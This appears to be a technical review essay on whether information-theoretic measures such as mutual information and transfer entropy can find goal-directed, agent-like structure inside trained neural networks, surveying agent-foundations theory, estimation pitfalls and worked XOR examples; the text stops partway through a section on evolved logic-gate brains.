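# Can information-theoretic measures locate agent-like structure inside trained neural networks?

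## What is being looked for, and the information theory it takes

A trained neural network is a large collection of simple numerical units whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Anyone who runs the network can record its activations, the numbers its units output on each input, in a large unlabelled table. Researchers have proposed several mathematical tools that might pick out from this table a part of the network that pursues a goal, including transfer entropy, causal emergence, Markov blankets and predictive information. All of them draw on information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They are attractive because they require no guess about what the network represents. A probe, the more usual tool, is a small model trained to read one property from the activations,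 so whoever trains it must first choose that property.

The search is for agent-like structure, meaning a part of a system that takes in information, keeps an internal state and selects outputs because of their consequences. In *Defining agents*, the research group Dovetail seeks a formal criterion for whether a system contains an agent and where in the system it is. Dovetail regards agents as dangerous, and expects that detecting one would involve finding its model of the world and its values, which would help interpretability researchers.

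### Where the question comes from

One source is agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to define mathematically what an agent is. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant wrote a post asking whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces the field's later work from that post. A system behaves like an agent if an outside observer sees it steer its surroundings toward some outcome in many different circumstances. Its architecture is the internal structure that produces this behaviour. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) takes the architecture to have three parts: a model of the world, a planner that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values that ranks those results.

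A giant look-up table that lists a good action for every possible sequence of observations behaves like an agent but contains no planner, so agent-like behaviour does not guarantee agent-like structure. To exclude such tables, Altair capped the length of a policy's description, where a policy is any rule that turns observations into actions. The table grows exponentially with time, and with yes-or-no observations it needs over a billion rows after thirty steps. Altair hoped for a result that would give the least "degree of agent structure" a policy must have, on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how long it ran, how close it came to ideal performance and how long its description is. But Altair did not define that degree, and said the idea was not yet even a conjecture.

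Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, set a stricter standard, under which the search process inside an agent should be a subsystem that takes in a goal, returns a plan and otherwise exchanges only noise with the rest of the system. A proof that something behaves as if it had such a subsystem does not meet this standard. Wentworth excludes, for example, the good regulator theorem, an old result often cited to show that whatever controls a system well must contain a model of it. Even the repaired version in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* shows only that the best regulator is equivalent to one that reconstructs the system's state and acts on it, and the regulator need not reconstruct anything internally.

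In a comment under Wentworth's post, Alex Flint doubted that an agent's world model and planner have to be separate. Flint compared an agent that builds a world model and then searches for a plan with a program that samples many possible world models, adjusts the plan slightly under each one, weights the adjustments by how well each model fits the data, and repeats. Flint expected the second program to settle on the same plan without ever storing a best guess about the world, but left open whether the most efficient version would have to separate modelling from planning. If trained networks resemble the second program, a search for a separate planner will find nothing, even in a network that plans well.

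Some theorems have since shown what information a capable agent must hold, but not where in the network it is held. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumed only low average regret, meaning a small average shortfall from the best achievable chance of success. Such an agent's memory must distinguish between histories that call for opposite, confident bets on the tasks tested. Nayebi also derives "informational modularity", but this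 requires only that the memory preserve the distinctions each family of tasks depends on, so a memory that spread every distinction across all its units would satisfy it.

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* derives structure from behaviour in a toy setting. The policies are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and the environment keeps growing. If a policy's total success grows faster than that of every policy that always takes the same action, it cannot be a finite look-up table with a default action, and its state diagram must have at least two distinct loops. This is real structure, but it is far from an agent, as the post acknowledges.

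The other source is artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in simulated worlds. These simulations also come without labels. In the Game of Life, every cell in a grid switches on or off by the same rule, and small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. People spot gliders at once, but the rule does not refer to them. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, sought a formula that would identify such patterns. The formula counts a pattern in space and time as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. It divides the pattern into parts in every possible way, scores each division by how much likelier the whole is than it would be if the parts were independent, and keeps the lowest score. Biehl points out that soap bubbles, which are not agents, also meet this criterion.

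Biehl's thesis starts from the view that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, but it defines only entities, action and perception. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) say that an entity acts if another entity could have been in its place, in exactly the same surroundings, and differed from it at the next step. Random events qualify as actions under this definition. To avoid counting such events as agents' actions, they looked to the choice of entities or to a definition of goal-directedness, which they did not have.

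### What a network consists of

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight fixed in training, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. Units come in layers, and each layer computes from what earlier layers put out. Most current language models are transformers, which work on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every token position a transformer has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, write the update in a form close to this:

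h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + m(t, ℓ) + Σⱼ a(t, ℓ, j)

Here h(t, ℓ) is the residual stream at position t after layer ℓ, m is the contribution of a block of ordinary units that works on one position at a time, and a is the contribution of the j-th attention head. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. Each one adds a weighted mixture of material from the current and earlier positions to the stream. Since every component writes to the same vector, a transformer has no obvious internal boundaries between parts.

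### Three things one might find

A search through such a system could turn up any of the following:

- the boundary of a whole agent, meaning the line between it and its surroundings;
- a goal-directed part inside a larger network, meaning a set of units that itself has agent-like structure;
- a representation of a goal, meaning activations that encode some outcome to bring about.

Finding one of these does not establish the others. Biehl's soap bubble, for example, has a boundary but no goal. Engineers set the outer boundary of a game-playing network when they connect it to the game, so finding that boundary adds nothing new. Finding a goal-directed part inside the network would be new, but the evidence for one is easy to overread. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) compares networks that had learned a robot's behaviours one after another. The researchers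 fed all the networks the same reference inputs, measured how similarly each pair of units responded, and sorted the units into blocks. Some blocks persisted from one behaviour to the next. A persistent block is a reasonable candidate subsystem, meaning any set of units that a measure scores as a possible agent. But units can respond together without selecting anything for its consequences, so persistence alone does not justify the word "self" in the title.

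There is better evidence for the representation of a goal. Sen Sharma and colleagues had a 64-layer coding model write programs with two to four sub-tasks each, and found 122 attention heads whose outputs encode the next sub-task. When they copied this encoding into an unfinished program in another programming language, the model wrote the same operation there up to 96 percent of the time, using different tokens. So the encoding affects what the model writes, and it specifies the operation but not the tokens used to express it.

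Those 122 heads are probably not a small agent inside the model. When the team blocked their access to the task description, the model still completed its sub-tasks about as well as before. Performance dropped sharply only when the team did the same to a broader set of 250 heads. The heads also do not seem to hold the goal as a lasting state. In a transformer, passing a computed result to a later token uses up a layer. The goal becomes readable only after about layer 40 of 64, which leaves about 24 layers for passing it on, but the team routinely saw goals persist for more than 30 tokens. The team's explanation, which further interventions partly support, is that the model keeps working out the goal from the instructions and the code written so far. Whatever pursues the goal therefore includes that text as well as the heads.

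Simpler cases also show the difference between encoding a goal and pursuing one. A language model that reads a story about a burglar may well encode the burglar's aim without any part of the model pursuing it. A chess program built only to win doesn't need a variable that represents winning, since the goal is implicit in how it ranks positions.

### Entropy, mutual information and two coins

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948, and three of its quantities are enough to build most of the measures. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable X, in bits:

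H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has zero. If training has fixed a network's goal, any activation that encoded the goal would be like the two-headed coin. It would take the same value on every input, so it would have zero entropy and could not share information with any other variable.

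Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair taken together. Conditional mutual information is what remains of this once a third variable is known:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X, Z) + H(Y, Z) − H(Z) − H(X, Y, Z)

Suppose X and Y are the results of tossing two fair coins, and Z is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match.

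| X | Y | Z = X XOR Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Each variable alone has 1 bit of entropy. Any two together have 2 bits, because all four combinations are equally likely. All three together also have 2 bits, since any two fix the third. The rest is arithmetic:

- I(X; Y) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The coins are independent.
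- I(X; Z) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and likewise for Y and Z. One coin alone reveals nothing about the XOR.
- I(X, Y; Z) = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. Both coins together determine it.
- I(X; Z | Y) = 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 1. Once Y is known, X settles Z completely.

If a unit in a network computed an XOR of two others, a scan that compared units in pairs would score every pair at zero and miss the connection. Conditioning can also remove information. If two units each copy the same input, they share 1 bit with each other, but they share none once the input is known. A measure's result therefore depends heavily on what it conditions on. Mutual information is also symmetric, I(X; Y) = I(Y; X), so by itself it cannot show which of two parts influences the other.

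*From Prediction to Self* (2026) measures both quantities in a small neural system. The conditional mutual information between the system's action and its next observation, given its internal state, was above zero, so its actions affected what it observed next. But a compressed readout of that state contained almost no information about whether the system was acting until the system received feedback about its own actions.

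High mutual information between a policy and its environment does not show that the policy has agent-like structure inside. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that a policy that is optimal for a non-constant reward carries exactly n log m bits of information about its environment, where n is the number of states the environment can be in and m is the number of actions available in each. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits. The calculation ignores the policy's inner workings by design, so a printed list of the best action for each state carries the same 20 bits.

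### Three tests for a measure

For a high score on a trained network to count as evidence of an agent, a measure needs a good answer to each of these:

1. Can anyone compute it on a real network?
2. Does it score agents high?
3. Does it score non-agents low?

The amount of computation required already limits which measures can be used on large networks. Biehl's measure, for example, takes a minimum over every way of dividing a pattern into parts. Ten variables can be divided in 115,975 ways and twenty in more than 51 trillion, and a layer of a language model has thousands of units. Biehl accepts that the measure can't be computed for large systems without significant approximations.

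Testing whether a measure scores agents high requires systems whose agency is not in dispute, which in practice are small simulated systems whose wiring the experimenter knows. The last test requires non-agent controls, which are systems known to pursue no goal and scored in the same way. This test is easy to skip because a high score on an agent already looks like success. The XOR of two fair coin flips is about the smallest such control. It pursues no goal, but the mutual information between one input and the output, given the other input, is a full bit.

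## Turning a network into random variables: time, noise and estimation

Mutual information is defined for random variables, so anyone applying it to a table of activations must first choose which numbers to treat as variables, what counts as a time step, and where the uncertainty comes from. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that theory does not fix the parts, the target or the timescale. Two people can therefore get different results for the same network without either making a mistake.

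### Which numbers to use

The smallest candidate for a variable is the activation of one unit, and the largest is a whole layer or the whole residual stream. An attention head falls in between, with a vector of many numbers as its output. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) reduced each head's output to its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This gives one number per head per token, which is easy to handle, though they acknowledge that it is a simplification. The outputs (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have length 5, but they push the residual stream in opposite directions. If a head encoded "go left" and "go right" as opposite vectors of equal length, their lengths wouldn't show which one it had chosen, and a search for goal-directed parts needs that information.

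In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second network to compress a set of activations into one code from a fixed list, with 1,024 possible codes for a block of 16 tokens and 64 for a single final-layer state. A variable with 64 values can share at most 6 bits with any other variable, however much information the original activations held, so they compare mutual information values only within one experiment and attach no meaning to their absolute size.

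The choice of variables changes what each part seems to do, even when no information is lost. In the earlier example, X and Y are fair coins and Z is their XOR. The pairs (X, Y) and (X, Z) describe the same state, since either can be worked out from the other. But Z alone carries the full bit about the XOR in (X, Z), while neither variable alone carries any information about it in (X, Y). The same problem arises in the residual stream, because the axes an analyst chooses need not be the directions the network uses.

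### What counts as time

Most of the proposed measures relate the past to the future, and a transformer's past can be defined in more than one way. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, distinguish a "vertical" path, which follows one token up through the layers, from a "horizontal" path, which follows the newest token at a fixed layer as the text grows.

*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) treats depth as time and computes the mutual information between consecutive layers for each unit of the residual stream. *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models* (2024) also treats successive transformer blocks as time steps. With this choice, researchers can follow a single computation from input to output. But every layer has its own weights, so the update rule differs at each step, and an average over steps mixes different rules. A given attention head also acts only once per token,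 so it has no earlier states along this axis.

The weights stay the same along the token axis, and each head produces a series of values. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used this axis, recording responses of 100 tokens. Jaca and colleagues write the step as H(t+1) = F(H(t)), where H holds the hidden states for the whole context window. Attention can reach back to any earlier position in that window, so if an analyst conditions only on a head's value at the previous token, information from the head's own older past may look like influence from another head.

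For a policy that plays a game or controls a robot, one step can be a full cycle of observation, action and change in the environment. This time axis fits the definition of agent-like structure best, because the policy's outputs affect its later inputs. Text generation has a weak version of the same loop, since each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. A policy without internal memory carries nothing from one environment step to the next, so any persistence measured across steps must come through the environment.

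Training steps are a fourth option. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated their measurement at successive training checkpoints of one model, Pythia-1B, and the pattern they had found in finished models was absent at the start and appeared gradually. This helps separate what a network has learned from what its architecture imposes. But the training algorithm produces each checkpoint from the previous one, so a strong link between past and future checkpoints does not show whether the running network contains an agent.

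The length of the time step is also unsettled. Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to state the lag they used and to report at least one alternative.

### One neuron, infinite information

A trained network is usually deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. The randomness has to come from elsewhere, such as the choice of inputs, the sampling of tokens or chance events in an environment. This causes a problem, which *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates with a single neuron.

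Suppose the neuron computes h = tanh(wx), where w is a fixed weight and x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The function tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1 and never gives two inputs the same output. If w is not zero, someone who knows h exactly can therefore calculate x to any number of decimal places. Each further decimal place adds information, so I(x; h) is infinite.

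To get a finite number, an analyst can divide the range of h into k equal bins and record only the bin, T. Once x is known there is no uncertainty left about T, so I(x; T) = H(T), and this is at most log₂ k. The limit is 3 bits for 8 bins and 6 bits for 64. Alternatively, the analyst can add random noise to h, which blurs nearby values together. For small w, where tanh is nearly a straight line, noise with standard deviation σ gives approximately

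I = ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²)

and this grows without limit as σ shrinks. A third approach is to pretend that x and h are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Their mutual information then depends only on their correlation ρ:

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

Working these out for three weights gives the following values in bits.

| Method | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
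| Exact | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 8 equal bins | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 64 equal bins | 3.7 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Added noise, σ = 0.01 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Gaussian formula | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

At w = 100 the neuron is saturated, with nearly every input sending it close to −1 or 1, so the binned value carries little more information than a coin flip. Binning and adding noise both give a higher value for the neuron with w = 1 than for the one with w = 0.1, while the Gaussian formula gives the opposite order. Comparisons between neurons, like the absolute numbers, can therefore depend on the method.

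With a finite dataset, the exact mutual information between the input x and the activations is finite but no more useful. If x is one of 4,096 equally likely inputs and each produces different activations, it is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits whatever the weights are.

### The information-bottleneck dispute

The information bottleneck theory of deep learning holds that networks do well on new data because they discard input information that is irrelevant to the answer. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby measured the mutual information between the input and each layer of a small tanh network as it trained, sorting each neuron's output into 30 bins. The mutual information rose and then fell, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby interpreted the fall as the compression the theory predicts.

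Saxe and colleagues reproduced the result with the original code, but the fall disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. They argue that training enlarges the weights, so the tanh units saturate and their values collect in the end bins, as in the move from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. ReLU units have no upper limit where values can collect. They also found networks that did well on new data without compressing, and tanh networks that compressed while overfitting, which weakens the proposed link between compression and good performance.

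Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the true mutual information with a fixed dataset is constant in a deterministic tanh network, so all the rises and falls in the published curves had to be estimation error. The binned values tracked a real geometric property of the activations that had been mistaken for mutual information. They reflected how tightly the network clustered inputs of the same class, because inputs with nearby activations share a bin.

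*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fitted the estimator to each layer's activity and found compression in networks without saturating units too. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) called estimating the information between input and layer in a deterministic network "problematic, if not futile". Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, in *Information Bottleneck* (2021), confirmed that results could support or refute the theory depending on the binning method.

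They avoided the estimation problem by studying quantized networks, whose activations take only a few distinct values, so the exact mutual information can be computed. In principle this works for any network on a real computer, since stored numbers have finite precision. At ordinary precision, though, almost every input gets its own state, so the exact value mostly reflects the number of inputs. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) defends binning, using it to obtain finite bounds on a network's error where the original mutual information is infinite. This justifies binning in a proof about generalisation, but it does not establish a correct bin size for comparing parts of a network.

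### Infinite flow between processes

Measures that follow two processes through time have the same problem. Transfer entropy from a process U to a process V is, in its simplest form, the conditional mutual information I(V(t+1); U(t) | V(t)). *The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) considers the case where U and V together determine the next state of V. If V's next state does not depend on U, the transfer entropy is zero. If it does, and V's current state alone still allows a continuous range of next states, the transfer entropy is infinite. For a deterministic network, transfer entropy therefore shows only whether one part affects another, which is usually already clear from the wiring and weights.

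Bian and Bollt then compared two ways of making the measure finite. Their test case multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a whole number d and keeps only the fractional part. A larger d scrambles the input more, so a useful measure should fall as d rises. Adding uniform noise of width ε gives log₂(1/ε) bits for every d, so it doesn't distinguish mild scrambling from severe. Dividing the range into L bins gives log₂ L − log₂ d bits when L is larger than d. With 300 bins, that is 7.2 bits for d = 2 and 4.9 bits for d = 10.

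This favours binning over noise, at least for comparisons at a fixed bin size. But the general version of their formula is a conjecture, and it covers only maps that stretch distances everywhere. In their second example, which also has regions that shrink distances, the formula predicted the trend correctly but did not match the computed values. A saturated tanh unit shrinks distances severely, so the formula is unreliable there.

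The mutual information between two single units is often finite. If h = x₁ + x₂ and the two inputs are independent standard normal variables, h carries only half a bit about x₁, because x₂ acts as noise. Once x₂ is known, h determines x₁ exactly, so the conditional mutual information is infinite. In a large network, the units an analyst leaves out act as noise in the same way. Conditioning on enough of them makes the information infinite again, and testing whether a candidate subsystem is cut off from its surroundings involves conditioning on much of the network.

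### Finite numbers and their biases

Every remedy builds in an error of its own. For binning, one error comes from the position and size of the bins and another from counting. With K₁ and K₂ possible values and N independent samples, a count-based estimate of mutual information is too high by about

(K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 64 bins per variable and 10,000 samples, the estimated mutual information between two independent variables is about 0.29 bits too high on average. The bias is upward because the true value is zero and a count-based estimate can never be negative. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues give the expression for this bias with a minus sign, so the correction they derive from it would double the bias instead of removing it. With their lists of 1,024 and 64 codes, keeping the bias below 0.1 bits takes about 465,000 samples.

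Conditioning on a third variable with 64 values multiplies the bias by about 64, because the data must now fill 64 separate tables. Riedl and Rosas similarly warn that errors compound when measuring synergy, because it is what remains after subtracting several large estimates.

Binning fails for wide layers. Ten neurons with 30 bins each have about 6 × 10¹⁴ joint states, so a few thousand inputs will nearly all land in different ones, and the estimate will reflect only the size of the dataset. Very large bins cause the opposite failure, because all the inputs fall into one bin and the estimate drops to zero.

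Noise is easier to defend when it is part of the network itself. Goldfeld and colleagues trained image classifiers with Gaussian noise added to every hidden unit, so the mutual information was finite and described the network as it ran. On handwritten digits, noise with standard deviation 0.1 raised the number of errors from 50 to 51, while 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. Estimation still needed many samples, because the number required grows exponentially with the number of units. For one small network, their theorem required 4 billion samples to keep the error near 0.8 nats (about 1.2 bits), though in practice 4 million gave stable results.

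Most trained models contain no such noise, so an analyst who adds it afterwards partly determines the result. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function but have different information values once noise is added to their hidden layers. In a ReLU network, doubling a layer's incoming weights and biases and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but the added noise is now half as large relative to the activations, so the measured information goes up.

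Gaussian estimators need far fewer samples because they use only the covariances between variables, but they detect only linear relationships. If x is symmetric around zero and y = x², the correlation and the estimate are both zero, although x determines y completely. A Gaussian copula estimator first replaces each variable's values with their ranks, rescales the ranks to a bell curve and then applies the same formula. This changes each variable's distribution but can't make a non-monotonic relationship linear, so the estimate for y = x² is still zero. For the tanh neuron, the rescaling undoes the squeezing and the correlation is exactly 1, so the estimate is infinite, which is correct but not useful.

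For activations that are not Gaussian, Riedl and Rosas recommend using either copulas or estimators that assume no particular distribution, and reporting how the result changes with sample size. Large networks are a problem for the Gaussian formulas too. A residual stream with 4,096 units has more than 8 million distinct variances and covariances, and the formulas fail when there are fewer samples than units.

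Learned estimators train a second network to estimate mutual information. One common type learns to distinguish real pairs of values from shuffled ones, and how well it does so gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The estimate is too low if the network is too small or poorly trained, and can be too high if the network memorises its training data. The estimate therefore partly reflects the ability of the added network, an objection that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues raise against probes. Their own learned codes can only lose information, which lowers the estimate, while counting the codes raises it, and the two errors need not cancel.

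A shuffled control catches some of these errors. Riedl and Rosas advise comparing each estimate with the same calculation on data shuffled in blocks of time, which keeps the short-range regularity within each series but breaks the link between different series. This matters for language models because neighbouring tokens are related, so 100 tokens carry less information than 100 independent samples. A joint distribution over two heads at two successive tokens also has 4,096 cells to fill, even with only 8 bins per variable.

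### How many ways to divide a network

So far the parts have been given in advance. To find an agent whose location is unknown, a method must also search over possible parts. The simplest search looks for the division of the units into two groups with the least information passing between them. For 64 units, there are 2⁶³ − 1 possible divisions, or about 9 × 10¹⁸, since swapping the groups gives the same division and neither group can be empty. A computer that scored a billion divisions per second would need almost 300 years to score them all.

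Neuroscientists face the same number of possible divisions when they measure how integrated a brain network is. According to *The global dynamical complexity of the human brain network*, a common restriction is to consider only divisions into roughly equal halves, but for 64 units this still leaves about 9 × 10¹⁷ divisions. That study avoids the search by splitting the network into its single units, which can be done in only one way. This gives a score for the whole network but no boundary around any part of it.

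*Information integration in large brain networks* uses spectral clustering, a fast method that treats the correlations between units as links of different strengths and cuts the network where the links are weak. In tests on systems small enough to search completely, its cuts matched the best division or came close in most cases. The alternative, Queyranne's algorithm, usually separated one unit from all the others. Such a cut may well let the least information across, because one unit has little to share, but it doesn't help find an agent made of many units.

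Another way to avoid the search is to learn a coarse description directly. In *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compress a system's state into a few variables, predict their next values and reconstruct the full state from the prediction. The method adjusts weights gradually instead of comparing every possible grouping. But each learned variable can depend on every unit in the system, so a good result need not identify a particular set of units as the agent.

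Splitting information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts is even harder. Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit for a full decomposition at five source variables, so studies of larger systems use pairs, triplets or summary scores instead. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) shows that one family of fast summary scores subtracts shared information repeatedly, and so tends to miss emergence as the number of parts grows. A large network may therefore get a low score even when emergence is present.

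## Transfer entropy: tracing which parts inform which

Since mutual information is symmetric, Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed transfer entropy in 2000 to supply a direction. From a process X to a process Y it is

T(X→Y) = I(Y(t+1); X past | Y past)

Transfer entropy from X to Y is the number of bits by which X's past reduces the uncertainty about Y's next value, for someone who already knows Y's past. The analyst chooses how many earlier values count as the past and often uses only the latest one.

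Schreiber conditioned on Y's past to exclude information that X and Y merely share. Suppose two units, X and Y, start at the same random value, 0 or 1, and both flip at every step. X's current value predicts Y's next value perfectly, so the mutual information between those two values is 1 bit. But Y's current value predicts its next value just as well, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is zero.

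Granger causality is an earlier measure of the same kind, from economics. X "Granger-causes" Y if adding X's past to a linear model based on Y's past makes its predictions of Y more accurate. The usual score is the natural logarithm of the error variance without X divided by the error variance with it. If Y(t+1) = X(t) + noise, and X and the noise are independent with variance 1, the error variance is 2 without X and 1 with it, so the Granger score is ln 2. For Gaussian processes, transfer entropy is half the Granger score, which here is ½ ln 2 nats, or 0.5 bits. Transfer entropy also detects nonlinear relationships, which a linear model can miss.

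To search for an agent this way, an analyst would compute the transfer entropy between every ordered pair of units, draw an arrow wherever it is clearly above zero, and look for a cluster that receives information from the inputs and drives both itself and the outputs. This covers most of the definition of agent-like structure, but not the requirement that the cluster selects its outputs because of their consequences.

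A ring of three units shows how much that omission matters. Each unit copies the one before it, and an output unit also copies the first. If the starting bits are random and the analyst conditions on one past value of the receiving unit, the arrows around the ring and to the output each carry 1 bit. The ring drives itself and its output without pursuing any goal. A false arrow also runs from the output back into the ring, because the output always holds the same bit as the second unit. If the analyst conditions on three past values instead, all the arrows vanish even though the copying has not changed, because every unit repeats itself every three steps.

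### What the arrows leave out

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, calculated the transfer entropies for all 16 logic gates with two binary inputs. The inputs X and Y are independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the gate sets the next value of Z.

An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs, X and Y, are 1. This happens a quarter of the time, so the output has 0.81 bits of entropy. If X is 0, the output is certain. If X is 1, the output equals Y, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing X therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, and the transfer entropy from X is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. The transfer entropy from Y is the same. The two sum to 0.62 bits, leaving 0.19 bits of the output's entropy unaccounted for.

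| Gate | Gates of this kind | Output entropy | X → Z | Y → Z | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy or negation of X (likewise for Y) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND, OR and their variants | 8 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| XOR and its negation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

XOR is the worst case and also the simplest form of comparison. A unit that signals whether the current heading, left or right, differs from the desired heading computes the XOR of the two. If both headings vary independently and evenly, neither has any transfer entropy to the unit, so the graph has no arrow from either heading to the unit, even though the network uses its goal there. If training has fixed the desired heading, an arrow from the current heading appears, but the goal still has no arrow because it never varies.

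### The argument that it is not a flow

James, Barnett and Crutchfield argued in *Information Flows?* (2016) that transfer entropy does not measure information flow. They use "flow from X to Y" to mean information in Y that was caused solely by X's past.

In one of their examples, X is a fair coin tossed at every step and Y(t+1) = X(t) XOR Y(t). Predicting Y's next value requires both X(t) and Y(t), since neither helps on its own. Yet the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, which is all the entropy Y has, because it measures how much X's past improves the prediction once Y's past is known. Doing the calculation in the other order would attribute the same bit to Y's past. The bit depends on both series together, so transfer entropy overestimates the flow from X.

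Their other example is the XOR gate in the table, where the transfer entropy from each input is zero although both inputs influence the output, Z. Conditioning on the other input as well raises each transfer entropy to 1 bit. The two values then add up to 2 bits, although Z holds only 1.

James and colleagues trace both errors to the belief that conditioning only removes information. Conditioning does remove information that both pasts carry, but it also adds information that they carry only in combination. They accept that transfer entropy measures how much one series helps to predict another, but they reject interpreting it as a transfer and regard graphs drawn from it as intrinsically flawed.

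For someone looking for agents, the overestimate is a smaller problem than a missing arrow, which can make one working part look like two. X does influence Y in the first example, so the arrow belongs in the graph even if its size is wrong.

### Two kinds of repair

One reply is to condition on several sources. For any deterministic gate, the transfer entropy from Y plus the transfer entropy from X given Y equals the output's full entropy, which is 0.31 + 0.5 = 0.81 bits for AND and 0 + 1 = 1 bit for XOR. However, in both sums, whichever input comes second receives the larger share.

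*Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a practical algorithm. For each target, the algorithm first selects the target's own past values that help to predict it. It then adds values from other units one at a time, choosing the one that helps most given those already selected, and finally drops any that have become redundant. On simulated networks of up to 100 nodes with 10,000 time samples, precision (the share of inferred links that were real) and recall (the share of real links that were found) both averaged over 98 percent.

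That is a strong result, but the simulations recorded every node and had statistics that did not change over time. Either condition may fail in a trained network. The algorithm can also miss a pure XOR, because it first tests each source alone and stops if none of them helps predict the target. Testing sources in pairs would fix this, but in a layer of 4,096 units every target has about 8.4 million pairs of possible sources.

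The other reply is to split transfer entropy into two parts. In *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, Williams and Beer (2011) separate influence that depends on the target's current state from influence that doesn't. If the target X copies the source Y, all the transfer is state-independent. If X flips when Y = 1 and stays the same when Y = 0, all of it is state-dependent. Williams and Beer connect this to control theory, where an open-loop controller ignores the state of the system it controls and a closed-loop controller reacts to it. In these terms, state-dependent transfer measures what closed-loop control could add to open-loop control.

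State-dependent transfer comes closer to agency, since an agent has to react to its situation. But it measures how far one process could be used to steer another, not whether anything is steering. For example, if a bit flips whenever a fair coin lands heads, the state-dependent transfer from the coin to the bit is one bit.

*Modes of Information Flow* (James et al., 2018) borrows a test from cryptography. It counts information as flowing from X to Y only if one person who sees X's past and another who sees Y's present could use it to agree on a key that stays secret from an eavesdropper who sees Y's past. For XOR this flow is zero, and the whole bit is classed as synergy, which is information available only from several sources together. The exact flow is hard to compute, so the paper uses an upper bound. Separating flow from synergy is more accurate than reporting a single number, but it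 still doesn't let us assign the XOR bit to a connection from any one source.

### A test on evolved digital brains

How often these failures matter depends on how often real circuits use such gates. To find out, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved small "digital brains", each with 16 binary neurons connected by two-input logic gates and wired according to a simulated genome. They evolved 100 populations for 10,000 generations on each of two tasks and took the best brain from each population.

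In motion detection, the brain receives two pixels at two successive moments and must report movement one way, the other way, or neither. In sound localisation, it receives sounds at two ears with a delay between them and must pick one of five directions. Perfect solutions evolved in 98 of the 100 motion-detection runs and 71 of the 100 sound-localisation runs.

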